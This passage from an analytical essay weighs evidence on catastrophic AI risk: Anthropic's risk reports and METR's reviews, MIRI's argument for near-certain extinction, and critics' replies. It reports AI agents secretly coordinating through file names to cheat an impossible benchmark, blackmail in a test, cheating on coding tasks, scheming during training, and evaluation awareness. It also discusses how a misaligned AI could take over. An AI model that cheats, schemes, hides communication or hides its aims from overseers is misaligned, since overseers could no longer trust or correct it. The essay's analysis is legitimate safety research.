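| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

No single line of evidence supports "very unlikely" on its own, so the conclusion depends on their combined strength, and therefore on how far they could fail for the same reasons. Two of the limitations Anthropic lists could each affect several lines. If models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, the assessments of both new and earlier models are weaker evidence. If models' tendencies can change suddenly with scale, experience with earlier models is a poor guide to new ones. The report also includes Claude's review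 of the risk assessment, but this can't add much support for Claim 3, since a misaligned model might have reason to approve the assessment.

The verbal ratings are also hard to use in a decision. In the earlier release example, the probability of disaster had to be below 1 in 1,000, but one reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. RobotCorp's case has the opposite problem because it gives a precise limit with almost no evidence for it.

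Outside reviewers have accepted some of Anthropic's recent conclusions and disputed others. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the model Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. In May METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

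How much reviewers can check depends on what the company shows them. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR did review parts of it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. But reviewers with this little access can examine a company's reasoning much better than its evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's, and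 that METR would publish the results of its assessments.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But the reviewers, who had extensive non-public data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, Anthropic was right about the risk in July but missed a warning about later models. The commentary on the August report says that Anthropic had become less sure of its "low" rating for this risk because models now scored too well on its best task-based tests for the tests to measure further progress.

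## The dispute over near-certain predictions of catastrophe

Anthropic rates the risk from its current models as low. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think disaster from future systems is almost certain. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI's research leaders make a similar claim in *The Problem*, putting the probability of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

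Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have a proof, or ask the other side for one. In their book's online supplement, on a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they answer no, because any proof about the real world might rest on a false assumption. They also deny that extinction is a "tail risk", a small chance worth insuring against. If AI were a car, their warning would be that it was heading for a cliff, not that its seatbelts were faulty.

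A near-certain prediction of catastrophe is much harder to defend than the claim that the risk is too high to accept. A 2% chance of extinction might justify a pause, but it would make the book's title false.

### The argument

MIRI's case has five main steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, so somebody will build a superintelligence unless governments prevent it.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because nothing else could finish long and difficult tasks.
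3. Present methods will give it goals that its developers did not intend, and they will not get a second chance to correct them.
4. Almost any such goal would give it reasons to get rid of people, or to use up what they need to live.
5. It would be able to do so.

For all five claims to have a 90% chance of being true together, each would need a probability of about 98% on average, given that the earlier ones are true. The chance of an unnoticed mistake in the reasoning also limits the total. Someone who is 80% sure that the reasoning is right, and who puts the chance of extinction at 99% if it is and 30% if it isn't, arrives at an overall chance of about 85%.

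A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that these questions matter, but they think the answers are predictable.

### Easy end points and hard paths

They are confident partly because an outcome can be much easier to predict than the way it comes about. The book's introduction is called "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and MIRI's favourite illustration is the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them, even though hardly anyone could predict its next ten moves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)), or about 1% of the available points.

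This is also why refuting a particular takeover story does little to weaken the argument. The book includes a long story about a fictional AI called Sable, which *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, says "isn't a prediction". A story with 20 details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a 1% chance of being right in every detail. Its ending could still be likely if most other stories end the same way.

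People can predict that Stockfish will win at chess because they have watched it play an enormous number of games and know that its programmers built it to win. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence. An equally strong program built to lose would lose just as predictably, so skill makes the outcome predictable only to someone who knows the goal.

MIRI answers that the goal hardly matters. Resources and control over the future help with nearly any goal, so taking them is a "default endpoint for a variety of paths". That may be right, but then the analogy with chess adds no support of its own. The argument depends on how many goals would really lead an AI to take resources and control, and on whether training is likely to produce a goal that would not.

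MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls human extinction the default consequence of superintelligence, but a default outcome is not necessarily a likely one. An airliner with nobody at the controls crashes by default, but this tells us little about the risk of flying, because airliners have pilots. To show that extinction is likely, MIRI also has to argue that the precautions developers will take won't be enough. It does argue this, and most of the dispute is about that argument.

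### Whether AI systems have goals

The claim that a superintelligence would pursue goals has become easier to defend. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 1998, recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls mainly arguing that an AI could not want to kill us unless it had wants.

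Gowers has since changed his mind. Kolen Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes him as saying that the probability of AI having wants is "basically 100%". He is referring to outward behaviour rather than feelings, specifically behaviour that we can reasonably describe as fulfilling aims a system has as a result of its training. Stockfish wants to win in this sense.

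His main evidence is an incident from July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity benchmark in which, by its creators' estimate, 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One agent found it could leave messages for the others in the names of files in a shared store of software, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, and within hours they could produce the answer to any task.

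The incident is strong evidence that present training produces systems that pursue an aim in ways their developers didn't foresee. It is weaker evidence that training produces the goals that worry MIRI. The agents were trying to pass an assigned test, which doesn't require a goal that outlasts the test. MIRI thinks this difference will shrink as developers train systems for longer tasks, and commercial pressure does favour such training. Still, a system could work on a project for a year and then stop, without having a goal that outlasts the project.

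### Whether the goals would be wrong

Most of the disagreement is about whether training would give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend. MIRI points out that developers don't write a model's goals directly. They use a process called gradient descent to adjust billions of numbers in the model until its behaviour scores well, and this keeps whatever produces that behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until junk food was invented. A superintelligence might similarly end up pursuing something that went along with helpfulness in training but no longer does later.

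Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give the best objection to this analogy with evolution. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they write that their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Evolution can change a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, whereas a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think this is much more like a person learning, as when a child who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is wrong very probably comes to think so too.

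MIRI had partly anticipated this objection. It grants that gradient descent is much less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions that work and then build on them. A defender could add that children are already disposed to absorb the values of the people around them, and that nobody knows whether a neural network absorbs values or only learns which answers people like. MIRI compares the network to a tiger trained not to eat its trainer. The tiger has learned what happens when it bites, but may not care about the trainer at all.

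The objection seriously weakens the evolution analogy as an argument for near-certainty. If human learning is as good a comparison as evolution, then we have one case in which training produced the wrong goals and another in which it often produces roughly the right ones, and neither supports a probability of 98%.

A reader who commented on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that an AI's goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous. People want different things from one another, and a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences might be disastrous. This supports MIRI's conclusion but requires a different argument from the book's.

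### Counting possible goals

MIRI also argues that most of the goals an AI might have would be fatal for us. It compares humanity's position to holding a lottery ticket, where not knowing the winning number doesn't make the odds even, because most tickets lose. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of this argument, which is that if we draw from a space containing many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

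Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument of this kind in a 2023 report on scheming, in which a model plays along during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal, so there are more possible schemers.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published on the AI Optimists blog. They pointed out that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks can't learn anything. If a network that has learned to sort pictures into ten kinds is shown 1,000 new ones, there are 10^1000 ways to label them, and fewer than one in 10^700 of these get at least 900 right. Nearly all the ways of fitting the old pictures therefore fail on the new ones, yet trained networks regularly succeed.

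Counting the possible goals is misleading because training doesn't choose among them at random, a point Thorstad made about the power-seeking theorems. Suppose there are a million bad goals for every good one, but training is 10 million times more likely to produce the good one than any particular bad one. The chance of getting the good one is then about 91%. The count is therefore no use without an estimate of how strongly training favours good goals.

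Carlsmith preferred a hazier version of the argument to the strict one, in which every goal is equally likely. He argued that many kinds of goal could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think that training avoids them all. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are capable of it and trained with ordinary methods.

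That seems a fair use of the argument, and it is far from 90%. MIRI can still reply that pictures are an easy case, because a wrong label would have lowered the network's score during training. A schemer would, by design, get the same score as an honest model, so the score can't favour either. The outcome then depends on which is easier for gradient descent to find, and we can't tell that from Belrose and Pope's example or from the lottery.

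### One critical try

Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by letting them fail, finding out why and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for a superintelligence. They argue that developers can test their ideas on it before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but that after that point the ideas have to work, because there is no chance to fix them.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AI systems that can't take over the world and those that can. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and correct them. They also point out that language models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

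The argument for near-certain catastrophe partly depends on how fast AI improves. MIRI's essay says that AI becomes vastly better than people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. In the online discussion of the essay, a critic replied that this is false for chess, mathematics and writing code, and a defender agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The critic thought that three years with AI systems at about the human level would make a takeover look about a third as likely. That would reduce MIRI's 90% to about 30%.

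Another defender replied that the argument doesn't depend on speed. If a city raises a dragon, then whether it grows up in a day or in ten years, at some point it will be able to burn the city down, and everything its keepers learned from the harmless baby has to hold for the adult at the first attempt. A critic answered that new circumstances alone don't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that someone who expects failure should say which difference will cause it.

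In the defender's example, two dozen things change when an AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers notice early signs of 12 and think of six more in advance, which leaves six that nobody foresaw. If each of the six has a 10% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving them all is 53%. If each has a 50% chance, it is under 2%. The argument for near-certainty depends on a figure close to 50%, but the dragon story gives no way to choose between that and 10%.

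Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment chief who joined its board in September 2026, thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but he disagrees that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures.

Everybody in the discussion took seriously the concern that a weak AI might behave well only because it can't yet win, which limits every test of the safety claim. The critical try, the first with an AI that could win, is therefore a real problem. It makes success uncertain, but more argument is needed to show that failure is nearly certain.

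### Whether everyone would die

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people. It could use the matter and energy they depend on. It might kill them to stop them from building a rival. And its factories could multiply so quickly that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if it had no interest in people.

One objection draws on the economist David Ricardo, who showed that even a partner who is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this stops being true when the stronger side gains more by taking what the weaker side has, just as people didn't go on trading with horses after they invented the car.

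A better objection is that an AI might care about people a little. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. MIRI's point about factories partly answers this, because an AI that started building on Earth would have to make some effort to keep people alive. But it would need only a very weak preference to do so, and a model trained on human writing might well have one. Many goals that its developers would consider wrong could still leave survivors. Permanent loss of control therefore seems considerably more likely than extinction, and the two should have separate probabilities.

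To argue that an AI could win a conflict with humanity, MIRI asks us to imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week would give them about 200 years of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need far fewer than we do. If we grant that such a system exists and wants to take over, it is hard to be confident that people would stop it. This is probably the strongest part of MIRI's case, and the part that depends least on how training works.

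### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett and colleagues mainly object to the book's method. The chapter that explains why AI would have the wrong goals contains a fictional dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models. They argue that a theory of how training works should predict something about existing models, because if it only makes predictions about superintelligence, nobody can test it until it is too late. They do say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence.

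Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its motives are. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning would also support absurd suspicions. They give the example of a coworker who brings biscuits to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everybody, and the biscuits fit both theories, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence.

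Yudkowsky had answered the general charge in early 2024 with *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about an investment fund that has paid every investor who withdrew after two years 144% of what they put in. The fund's spokesman says that expecting the same return next time is empirical, while suspecting fraud is mere theory. But expecting the payments to continue is also a theory. An honest fund and a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, would both have paid out so far, so the payments have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and don't favour either explanation.

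He also argues that being easy to refute is only one virtue among several. If you think a coin is fair and I think it always lands heads, one toss has a 50% chance of refuting me and no chance of refuting you. My view is easier to refute, but that doesn't make it the more scientific view of coins in general.

Yudkowsky is right about the logic, but his fund example and the biscuit example use the same argument with different starting probabilities. In both, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it leaves our opinions where they started. Those opinions were very different because impossibly steady funds have often been frauds and colleagues almost never poison people. Yudkowsky agrees that we should judge the fund by what we know about the kinds of scheme that exist. We have no such record for superintelligence, so the dialogue explains why good behaviour doesn't refute the danger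 without giving us a reason to think the danger is likely.

The reply also creates a difficulty for its own side, because anyone who counts misconduct by AI models as support for the book's theory has to accept that a clean record would have counted against it. The book's supplement lists six kinds of misconduct from 2025 as what the theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If such incidents had a 90% chance of appearing by now under the theory and a 30% chance otherwise, seeing them favours the theory by 3 to 1. Seeing none would have counted against it by 7 to 1 (0.7/0.1). MIRI could consistently say that this holds only for models too weak to hide their motives, but that would make now the best time to test the theory.

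### Scoring the evidence from 2025 and 2026

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. The book's supplement says that the six cases fit a theory of "alien drives" and contradict the view that it's easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour in all six cases is recognisably human. They argue that a model that called itself "MechaHitler" was copying a real person, and that models that flatter or cheat are copying people too.

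Neither side assigns likelihood ratios to this evidence, so the ratios below are rough guesses at what each would say. A ratio above 1 favours the theory that current training gives models drives that would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone.

| Evidence | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models behave well in almost all ordinary use | 1 | 1/5 |
| The six kinds of misconduct from 2025 | 3 | 1/2 |
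| The Mythos 5 attack and the Hugging Face incident in 2026 | 4 | 2 |
| Newer Claude models attacked far less in the UK AISI scenarios | 1 | 1/3 |
| All four multiplied together | 12 | 1/15 |

Two people who began with even odds would end up at 92% and 6%. They could have read all the same papers.

The 2026 incidents are the only item that both sides would probably count in the same direction. Barnett and colleagues wrote before the incidents, but they had named reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) as one of the more plausible risks and would presumably see the incidents as a serious example of it. A ratio of 2 seems about right only if the alternative is that alignment is easy. If the alternative is mere determination to finish tasks, the incidents barely help to distinguish between the two explanations.

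The other scores look too extreme. Ordinary good behaviour should count slightly against Yudkowsky and Soares because, according to Barnett and colleagues, neither predicted that systems with today's abilities would be this easy to make friendly. But it shouldn't count by a factor of 5, because a model with the wrong goals could easily behave well when asked for a recipe. The 2025 cases show that training often misses its target, whether or not the result resembles a human vice. The fall in attacks may only reflect models getting better at recognising tests.

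The pieces of evidence also overlap, because much of the misconduct may come from training that rewards finished tasks. Multiplying their likelihood ratios therefore overstates their combined strength. A fair overall ratio is probably between 1/3 and 3, which is too weak to move an undecided person to 90% or to 1%. People who hold either view reached it mostly through theory.

### Newcomers trained in proof

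Several well-known mathematicians took up the question in 2026. Jacob Tsimerman left mathematical research to work on AI safety, and 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president in September. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), Ben Green writes that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that the speed of AI development is very worrying.

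These experts can judge independently the claim that AI won't stop at the human level, because they have watched AI solve problems they had failed to solve. Their expertise supports that claim, but it gives them no special knowledge of what goals a model has.

Gowers's essay is more useful because he describes how his opinion changed. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared it would force responsibilities on him. When he agreed to advise Tsimerman's institute, he decided to think about the subject properly, and he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours of getting a copy. He found it better than he had expected.

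He describes the debate as having layers, with the objections that first occur to everyone at the bottom, then the standard answers, then the replies to those answers. He decided that his own objections all belonged to the bottom layer, and he wants people who dismiss the risk for such reasons to see that they have more work to do. He says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular position.

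Cheung reconstructs Gowers's reasoning as a product of three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has wants, and that it is able to if it wants to. Gowers puts the first at nearly 1, but the other two would still have to average about 95% to give a total of 90%. Gowers, a careful reader who began as a sceptic, accepted one premise almost completely and came to respect the argument, but he was far less confident in its conclusion than its proponents are. Although this is a single case and he was writing for people at an early stage, it suggests that the argument is strong enough to influence an expert in proof but too incomplete to convince one fully.

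### The numbers people give

People call the probability that AI causes a catastrophe "p(doom)". The term became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several other estimates. Steven Pinker's sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) gives two more, both from the blogger Scott Alexander. Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports forecasts made by AI systems for a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting.

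| Who | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | None given | Above 90% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone | None given | About 50% |
| Scott Alexander | Extinction by AI | None given | 20% to 33% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction by AI | None given | 10% to 20% |
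| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Below 5% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 | Below 0.5% |

These are estimates of different things. MIRI's figure is conditional on governments not acting. Someone who agreed with it, but thought there was an even chance of a response that removed the danger, would put the probability of extinction at only about 45%. Amodei's figure might also cover disasters that most people survive.

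The time span matters just as much. If Hubinger's yearly risk stayed constant, 10% in a decade would come to about 22% by 2050, more than four times the AI forecasters' upper limit for an event that would kill far fewer people. Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which makes the yearly risk about two and a half times higher.

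Some people also give different figures at different times. MIRI quotes Hinton as suggesting a 10% risk within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. In a recent BBC interview he called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. People can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of motion, but extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to restrict people's freedom because of somebody else's hunch.

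In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold worries that when the head of alignment science at an AI company says 10%, most people assume the number comes from a field with a record of successful predictions.

Harford's objection is more practical. Tetlock improved forecasting by making people define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait to see who was right. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. He also doubts that even an accurate estimate would help much. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Harford thinks that trading p(doom) estimates may similarly distract people from asking how to regulate AI or prevent particular harms.

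Survival is poor evidence about the more moderate forecasts. If there has been no catastrophe by 2036, a forecaster who gave catastrophe a 10% chance will have assigned a probability of 0.9 to what happened, and one who gave it a 0.5% chance will have assigned 0.995, a ratio of only 1.1. MIRI's claim is much easier to test. If somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods and people survive, a forecaster who gave survival a 10% chance will have done worse by a factor of about 10 than one who was sure of it. If people did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

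There are still good reasons to state numbers. They are clearer than ratings such as Anthropic's "low", and they make inconsistencies easier to see, as when someone gives a 30% chance of extinction but their premises multiply to 5%. A government that refuses to use probabilities must also still decide whether to permit the next model. Tetlock's project partly addresses the lack of a track record by having forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths. Those predictions can be checked, though a forecaster who is good at making them could still be badly wrong about extinction.

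How reliable an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a government would halt work on superintelligence if it thought the chance of extinction was above 1%. It wouldn't need to choose between Hubinger's estimate and MIRI's, because both are far above 1%, and whether the risk was 20% or 90% wouldn't change its decision. It would still need to decide whether estimates below 1% are credible. If the drawbacks of halting were large enough to raise the threshold to 50%, the case for near-certainty would matter a great deal, and the arguments for it are much less secure than the arguments for taking the risk seriously.
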